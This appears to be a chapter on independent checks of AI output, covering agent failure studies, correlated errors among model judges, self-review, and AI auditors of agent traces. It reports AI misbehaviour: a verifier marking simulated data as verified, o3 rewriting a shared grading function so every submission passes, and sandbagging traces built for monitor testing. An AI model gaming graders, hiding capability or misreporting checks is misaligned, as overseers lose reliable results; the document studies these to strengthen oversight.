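A judge with separate criteria, tests, inputs and funding can still change nothing if people or agents are free to ignore it, which is a reason to treat authority as part of independence. One practical sign of authority, from the 2011 bank guidance, is a record of cases in which someone changed a model or stopped using it because of the validators' findings. For the contract reviewer, this record would show how many rejected summaries the extractor corrected, how many the accounts department used to make payments anyway, and who allowed it. A high share of overruled rejections might mean that the reviewer is wrong too often or that the team doesn't like being held up. Checking what happened after those payments would help to tell which.

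Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied what happened to contrary evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. They traced the error in each run from where it first entered to the final failure.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

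An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the team responded in 34, usually with a new plan or another attempt. No response completely removed the wrong belief, plan or record that was causing the failure, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the wrong belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures need some care because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and the researchers did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators on the same questions. They compared its choice of where the error began with an existing human label for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. Perfect agreement would not be expected, since the labels answer slightly different questions.

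A bigger limitation is that the sample included only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded. It is therefore unsurprising that no response removed the faulty state, and the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. The 72% is more informative because it suggests that failing teams often had the information they needed.

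The figures also do not show that a lack of authority was the problem. An agent that never mentions the evidence may have missed it. A lack of authority is a more plausible explanation for the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence, and for 14 others in which an agent only expressed doubt, such as by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up.

Two other findings bear on control more directly. In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task instead of the real question. A judge that receives its instructions from that manager will check the answer to the wrong question. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A judge within the team can't block an answer released this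 way. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a plain text search, so they don't depend on the AI annotation.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested who takes responsibility when several agents share a job. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight coders, all on the same Claude model) wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a balance.

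With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone.

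The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to do less about a problem that others could also deal with. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would miss patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents' programs scored 24 points higher than teams' programs. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

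Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A coder couldn't finish a piece of work without a reviewer's approval, but each approval covered only that piece, and the failure to catch sepsis was in the program as a whole.

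Making one coder the safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, no matter who wrote it. On the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and by about 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document. Using both was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

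This is decent evidence that a check needs authority and a clear owner, but it supports only part of the control view. The safety lead was one of the coders, ran on the same model and got its assignment from the same manager, so by the engineers' standard it had no independence. It could also rewrite the code, so it was judging work that was partly its own, which an auditor would call a self-review threat.

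A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, came closer to outside control because the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. However, another Claude model gave the scores, and for most of the newer models, teams and single agents differed little to begin with.

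All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model read the sepsis and news transcripts for signs of diffused responsibility. The sepsis score also measures how a team balanced two conflicting goals, since catching more cases meant treating more patients at $4,000 each. A safety lead that shifts this balance towards caution won't necessarily be better at noticing a wrong number in a contract summary.

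### What separate control costs

Critics of this view object that separate control makes checks slower and leaves reviewers less familiar with the system. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to arrive. Outsiders also have to learn the system. A reviewer from another department has to discover that one supplier's scans often lose the last page, which the extractor's developers may already know. If every rejected summary waits a week for the finance department's decision, the company may pay late, which the reviewer was supposed to prevent.

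Supporters of this view reply that the people who control a check can leave some of the checking to others and can work with the developers. Even in the classical arrangement, the outside team usually works closely with the developers but reports to someone else. NASA brings its checkers into technical meetings from the start of a project because problems found late cost more to fix.

In the contract system, the vendor's engineers could write most of the reviewer's rules and explain the problem with the scans. The company's finance department would approve any change to the rules, keep some test contracts that the vendor never sees, and decide who may overrule a rejection. The department would spend its time on occasional changes and disputed cases, and most summaries would pass without delay. It could also require a person's approval only for large payments, just as NASA's checkers concentrate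 on the riskiest parts of the software because they can't examine all of it.

Separate control may partly offset its cost by making developers more careful. The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team had this effect, but this was an impression, not a measurement. There is no particular reason to expect the same effect on a model, though the engineers who configure it might respond to an outside team.

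However, moving control to the customer doesn't always remove the conflict of interest. The 2011 bank guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour. Accounts staff may be quicker to question a summary that gives them 15 days to pay than one that gives them 60. So the customer should also think about which mistakes its own staff would be happy to leave uncorrected.

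Controlling the check also doesn't improve the judge's knowledge. The finance department could choose its own reviewer, pay for it, write its rules and give it the power to block any payment. If that reviewer reads "30 days end of month" as 30 days from the invoice date, as the extractor did, it will still approve the wrong summary.

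## Whether two checkers miss the same errors, and how to measure it

A company might add a second reviewer to the contract system to catch what the first one misses, but the second approval adds nothing when both misread a contract in the same way. People who want reviewers from different vendors expect the models to make different mistakes because the vendors train them separately. Critics reply that the models also share misreadings, because the vendors train on much of the same text with similar methods.

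Both sides are probably partly right, so the important question is how often two judges accept the same wrong output, which an auditor can measure.

### The chance that both judges accept a wrong output

Two judges accept a wrong output with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, their false acceptance rates, and they both accept it with probability $J$. If their mistakes were independent, $J$ would equal $m_1m_2$. The difference $J - m_1m_2$ is the covariance of their mistakes among wrong outputs, and it is positive when they tend to miss the same ones.

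The possible size of the covariance depends on the error rates, so statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations. A mistake that happens with probability $m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The result is the error correlation, phi:

$$\phi = \frac{J - m_1m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}.$$

Solving for $J$ gives the chance that both judges accept a wrong output:

$$J = m_1m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

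The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that check the same claims.

For an invented example, suppose the company collects 60 wrong contract summaries and gives all of them to reviewers from two vendors.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
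|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Judge A rejects | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Judge A accepts 65% of the 60 wrong summaries and judge B accepts 40%. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would accept 0.65 × 0.40 × 60 = 15.6 of them. They both accept 20, or 33.3%, so phi is (0.333 − 0.26) / 0.234, or about 0.31.

If the company pays only when both judges accept, 20 of the wrong summaries get through, compared with 24 if it uses judge B alone. Adding judge A therefore catches four more errors. It would catch about eight more if the judges' errors were uncorrelated, so the correlation removes about half the benefit of adding judge A. If the company paid when either judge accepted, 43 would get through, and it would be better off using judge B alone.

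Judge B shares 20 of its 24 errors with judge A, so a phi of 0.31 doesn't mean that the judges share 31% of their errors. Phi can't reach 1 in this example because the judges accept different numbers of wrong summaries. Even if judge A had accepted all 24 wrong summaries that judge B accepted, phi would be only 0.60.

Sixty cases are also too few for precise estimates. The 95% interval for judge A's false acceptance rate runs from about 52% to 76%, and a rough interval for phi runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The company can conclude that the judges' mistakes are probably related, but it can't tell how strongly. With 600 wrong summaries and the same rate, the interval for judge A would narrow to about 61% to 69%.

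### Why separately built checkers fail together

Two judges can have a high phi without sharing any training data, because some mistakes are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of the wrong summaries contain an obvious mistake, which each judge accepts 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which each judge accepts 90% of the time. Suppose also that neither judge's verdict on a summary influences the other's.

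Each judge accepts 50% of the wrong summaries overall. Both judges accept 1% of the summaries with obvious mistakes and 81% of those with subtle ones, which comes to 41% overall, compared with the 25% predicted by multiplying their individual rates. Phi is 0.64, entirely because some mistakes are harder to catch than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of this kind for separately written programs. In terms of judges, let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a judge accepts the wrong output $x$. If two judges have the same $\theta$ and reach their verdicts separately, then

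$$J = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $m$ is the average of $\theta$. The variance is zero only if every wrong output is equally hard to catch, which almost never happens. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same idea to combinations of fault-finding techniques, which are closer to judges than the original programs were.

If the judges find different things difficult, the variance is replaced by the covariance between their difficulty functions, which can be negative. A program that compares figures will catch a wrong number of days every time but miss any misleading description of the dispute clause. A model might do the reverse. Such a pair could share fewer errors than expected by chance, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check and not only different models.

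This theory mattered to engineers because some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs and compared the results. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

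Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

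This fits the idea that difficulty causes shared failures, which Knight and Leveson offered only as one possible explanation. They also warned that their result came from a single problem. It showed that running several programs might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that doing so was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Agents using models from several vendors made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common shared mistake was using the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three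 languages and in programs by several vendors' agents.

Running several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three. On average, the groups failed on 131 inputs, while single programs failed on 387. But one unusually bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less with shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Similarly, a panel of judges should be able to outvote one judge's odd verdict, but not a mistake that most of its members make.

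### Do models from different companies give the same wrong answers?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

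Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A well-written test has tempting wrong answers, so two people who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The figures also don't show how often two models fail together, because they only cover questions that both models got wrong. Two very accurate models might seldom fail on the same question, but give the same wrong answer nearly every time they do.

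The measure is more directly relevant to a judge that answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer exactly when it has made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges this way, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the question wrong.

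### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers sometimes have a panel of models judge an output and take the majority vote. If each judge is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a larger panel should be more accurate, and a large enough one should almost never be wrong.

Correlation limits this benefit. Suppose $k$ judges are about equally variable and have an average error correlation of $\phi$. The variance of their average error is then $1 + (k-1)\phi$ times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The effective number of judges is the number of uncorrelated judges that would give the same variance:

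$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average phi was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 uncorrelated ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise the effective number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

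Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others. The table includes a second set of sentence pairs and a task in which the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations.

| | Sentence pairs, main set | Sentence pairs, second set | Choice of explanation |
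|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel was no better than its best member on the main set and clearly worse on the other two. Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. On the main set, they all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

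Combining the judges' votes in more sophisticated ways hardly helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and, separately, estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, but these methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of it on one additional dataset but made the panel less accurate on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.456.

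Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The average phi was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

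Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges disagreed with the most common human answer on 51 pairs, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the people had chosen that answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

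Shared difficulty is harder to rule out. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average phi fell to 0.06. This suggests that difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. But a pair may confuse most models even when people agree on it, and the shuffle doesn't control for that kind of difficulty.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) tested 32 newer models from ten companies on the same three kinds of task. By Kohli's formula, the panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 judges. Having 23 more judges than Kohli brought no visible gain, though this isn't a controlled comparison because the models and test items weren't identical.

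The number depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li also measured how closely the split of votes among the models matched the split of opinion among people. On that measure, the 32 models did as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.75 people, which is somewhat more than two but still far fewer than 32.

Choosing panel members carefully helped more than adding members. Li, Yu and Li examined every possible panel of five and of seven, on these tasks and on a set of online comments. In all eight cases, some other panel was more accurate and had more diverse errors than the panel of the most accurate individual models. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the main measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd individually and replaced models from the top six. The gain may be smaller on new items, because they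 selected and evaluated the panels on the same items.

A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for an online shop. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Also, without labelled examples, a developer can't tell which judge is best, and a vote at least avoids relying on the worst.

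### Why these numbers may not apply to another system

Most of these panels classified short texts, and phi can be quite different on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts of uncertain events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation may be high partly because nobody could have predicted some of the outcomes. If three forecasters sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error.

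Judges' errors seem to overlap less on long outputs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and records of coding work, which averaged about 49,000 tokens for the coding records, met specific requirements. Errors from pairs of judges among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that such judges aren't interchangeable. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional requirements as mandatory when checking the coding records, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

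This is evidence for using different models, but the low overlap is less impressive than it seems because the judges made few errors. Suppose two judges each err on 8% of items, and overlap means the items both got wrong as a share of those at least one got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be only about 4%. An overlap of 16% corresponds to a phi of about 0.2, which is lower than Kohli's average but not close to zero.

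Kohli's phi covers all items, but the formula for joint acceptance uses phi among wrong outputs only. The two can differ even on the same test. Suppose the company adds 540 correct summaries to its 60 wrong ones, and each judge wrongly rejects 22 of the correct ones. Suppose also that the judges' errors are unrelated within each group. Phi over all 600 summaries would still be about 0.25, because both judges err much more often on wrong summaries than on correct ones.

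An auditor who put that 0.25 into the formula would overestimate how many false acceptances the judges share. A company therefore can't use a published phi, or an effective number calculated from it, to predict how many wrong summaries will pass two reviewers.

Phi also doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, called a decision model. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, and conventions that the written criteria left out. If the criteria cause the errors, the company needs to rewrite them, because using another vendor's model won't help.

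### What to measure instead of counting vendors

The number of vendors is a poor guide to how many errors two judges share. In Kohli's panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors had a phi correlation of 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's but only 0.16 with Llama 4 Scout's. Both pairs involve two vendors, so counting vendors would make them look equally independent.

Even when changing families lowers phi, it may not prevent many shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, average phi was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, phi was also lower across families, but that share was slightly higher.

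A modest reduction in phi could lower the rate of shared acceptances by only about one percentage point, because roughly half of them came from the formula's first term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models came from the same family was little help in predicting the rate for that pair.

The auditor should instead give both judges the same wrong outputs, in the form they would see in use, and count how many both accept. From the company's 60 summaries, the auditor could report these figures:

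| Measurement | Result | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries accepted by A and by B | 39 and 24 of 60 | How lenient each judge is |
| Wrong summaries accepted by both | 20 of 60 | What gets through if both must approve |
| Judge B's misses that judge A catches | 4 of 24 | What judge A adds to judge B |
| Phi among wrong summaries | 0.31, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 | How far the overlap exceeds chance |

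The second and third rows matter most for deciding whether to add another judge. Phi helps explain them but isn't enough on its own, because two very lenient judges can have a phi of zero and still accept most of the same errors. The auditor also needs a sample of correct summaries to measure false rejections, which usually increase when two judges must approve each summary.

Sorting the shared misses by type can reveal a common cause. If 15 of the 20 summaries that both judges accepted had overlooked an amendment, the judges may never have received the amendments, or their criteria may not mention them. Fixing that would probably catch more errors than adding a judge from a third vendor. The wrong summaries should also come from the generator the company uses, because if one judge runs on the same model, own-error dependence will show up only on that model's mistakes.

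Finding wrong summaries takes people time, but an auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving two judges pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true. For a contract, an auditor might give each judge "the payment deadline is 30 days" in one session and "the payment deadline is not 30 days" in another. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both judges accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

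This gives a minimum number of shared errors, and the true number may be much higher. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, depending on the dataset, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions alone could establish that only 2% to 11% were false. If both judges accept the wrong deadline and reject the right one, they don't contradict themselves, and someone has to read the contract to find the mistake.

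## Whether a judge's ability matters more than its independence

Replacing a judge to reduce shared errors can let more errors through. Suppose the contract extractor and its reviewer run on the same strong model, and the company worries that they make the same mistakes. It moves the review to a cheaper model from another vendor. The old reviewer accepted 40 of every 100 wrong summaries. The new one is less likely to repeat the extractor's mistakes, but it often misreads long contracts and accepts 60. As a result, the company pays more suppliers on the wrong date, even though the review is more independent.

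People who put ability first expect independent judges to often be weaker than the model they judge. Developers tend to use the best model they can afford for the writing, which leaves mostly weaker models as outside judges. People who put independence first reply that even a very able judge will miss mistakes it would have made itself.

Who is right in a given case depends on two numbers. Let $o$ be the share of other models' wrong outputs that a strong judge accepts, and let $\kappa$ be the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the output is its own. The judge then accepts

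$$m_{\text{own}} = \frac{\kappa o}{1 - o + \kappa o}$$

of its own wrong outputs, and an outsider is safer only if it accepts fewer of them than that. In the VeriMap audit, $\kappa$ ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. An outsider that accepts 50% of them would be a bad replacement in the first case and a good one in the second. Those values may not hold for contracts, but they suggest that neither side can be right about every system.

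### An experiment with insiders and outsiders

Song compared reviewers of different ability on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors, such as false facts or missing functions, were then planted in each artifact, for a total of 150.

Four of the ten review conditions used Opus 4.6 itself. The other six used an outside model: GPT-5.4 (the strongest of the three), Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the light and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each outside model reviewed the work both with and without the original request. Every condition covered every artifact three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

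A program compared each reviewer's reported faults with the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported faults that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. A reviewer that found every error but added nine false alarms for each would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

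| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
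| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session as a sub-agent | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two because each figure is an average over many reviews.

GPT-5.4's 32.3% is not significantly higher than the 28.6% Opus 4.6 scored in a fresh session. The 1.5-point gap between fresh-session and same-session review isn't significant either. Only the second pass in the same session was significantly worse than a fresh session.

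The gap between the strongest and weakest outsiders was larger, at 8.3 points. That fits the idea that ability matters more than independence, but the evidence is weak. The uncorrected p-value is 0.02, and the result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

F1 also hides differences in precision and recall that would matter to a cautious company. Gemini Flash had the highest precision and the lowest recall, so it usually missed errors but was relatively reliable when it reported one. GPT-5.4 found about 38% of the planted errors, 11 points more than Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. The significance tests cover only F1, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

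The results differ by type of work. On code, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session had the highest F1, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Opus conditions. Even Gemini Flash, which came near the bottom overall, scored higher there than Opus, the stronger model, which had written the tutorials. This is some evidence against the view that ability matters more than independence, though the experiment has only ten tutorials.

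### What two reviews found together

One fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) that two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 found. Of those 85 errors, both reviewers found 35, only Opus found 21, and only GPT-5.4 found 29. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

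The mixed pair may have done well mainly because it contained a better reviewer, rather than because its reviewers were independent. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as two Opus reviews together. Of the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82. The difference is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10, so it could easily be zero.

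The design can't separate ability from independence because every artifact came from one generator, so GPT-5.4 was always an outsider and Opus 4.6 was always an insider. The results would look much the same whether GPT-5.4 is good at finding errors in anyone's work or only in another model's work. GPT-5.4 also belonged to a later generation than the Gemini models and ran under different system instructions from the other reviewers.

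The experiment has several other weaknesses:

- One person designed it, ran it and analysed it, with a great deal of help from Claude Code.
- Nobody checked the scoring program's matches by hand. A reported fault on the right line counts as a match even if it describes the wrong problem, and a real fault that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.
- The program compares keywords with Korean descriptions, but in one of the three runs Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English. It may therefore have scored too low.
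- The mixed pair's 56.7% is the highest of several possible figures. Other combinations of runs gave totals from 44.7% upwards, while pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song also excluded one of the three same-session runs. In that run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so there was no proof that a model had produced the records. Including the run would have increased fresh-session review's lead over same-session review from 1.5 points to about 4. The other Opus records also lack the original model output, and the paper treats them as unverified.

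The experiment is also a limited test of shared mistakes. According to the paper's logs, Opus 4.6 planted the errors itself, in separate sessions, so it could recognise them as errors. The experiment therefore contains few mistakes that the generator believes to be correct, and probably overstates how well an insider would perform in use.

### When checking is easier than producing

The best argument for letting a model check its own work is that checking is often easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 15,066,049 takes a long time by hand, but checking that 3,571 × 4,219 gives that number takes a minute. A model that couldn't be trusted to find the factors could still confirm them, even if it had proposed them itself.

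The argument works here because the check uses a different method from the original work and takes fewer steps. It fails when the judge has to repeat the work. For example, to check that a contract allows "30 days", a reviewer has to find the payment clause and interpret it, which is almost everything the extractor did. The developer can shorten the check by requiring the extractor to quote the clause and give its page, so that the reviewer only has to look there and compare.

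The kind of mistake the generator made also matters. A second look can catch a slip, such as a figure copied from the wrong line, but not a misreading of a phrase the model doesn't understand.

Omissions are particularly hard to check. A reviewer can confirm a quotation in seconds, but has to read the whole contract and decide what matters to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important. In Song's experiment, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, an outsider and apparently a better reviewer, found 58% and 21%. Those advantages helped it find factual errors but made almost no difference to how many omissions it found.

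Self-checking is most promising when the judge has everything it needs, the check is shorter than the work, and the likely mistakes are slips. Logic puzzles meet all three conditions, which may be why second passes worked so well on them in Stav and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the model has to carry out the check rather than just read the answer and find it plausible. Earlier research gives some reason for caution. Song notes that on ReaLMistake and BIG-Bench Mistake, two collections of wrong model answers from 2024, even the strong models of the time detected few errors.

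### AI auditors and the cost of false alarms

A judge also needs the ability to avoid flagging good work. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested models that read other agents' traces, measuring both how well they caught misbehaviour and how well they avoided false alarms. They used MALT, a dataset that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built to test its own monitoring systems. MALT contains traces of agents doing software and research tasks, with human-reviewed labels.

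Some of the agents had cheated to get a high score, which is called reward hacking. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to solve a programming problem, but it found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it and changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor model identified this as cheating. Other traces contained sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had created most of these by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from the record of its reasoning.

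Hall and Thompson tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tried, and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. When they allowed an auditor to flag 5% of harmless traces, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98%, so newer models had little room to improve on it.

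A 5% rate of false alarms may seem low, but its cost depends on how rare misbehaviour is. Let $b$ be the share of traces that contain misbehaviour, $t$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $r$ the share of harmless traces that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)r}.$$

With $t$ at 98% and $r$ at 5%, an auditor that reads 10,000 traces would produce these results:

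| Traces with misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 100 (1%) | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | 500 | 2% |

In the middle row, a person who spent 20 minutes on each alarm would need almost 200 hours to confirm 98 cases. OpenTools reports 3 false alarms for every 2 real catches. An auditor with these error rates would produce that ratio if about 3% of traces contained misbehaviour.

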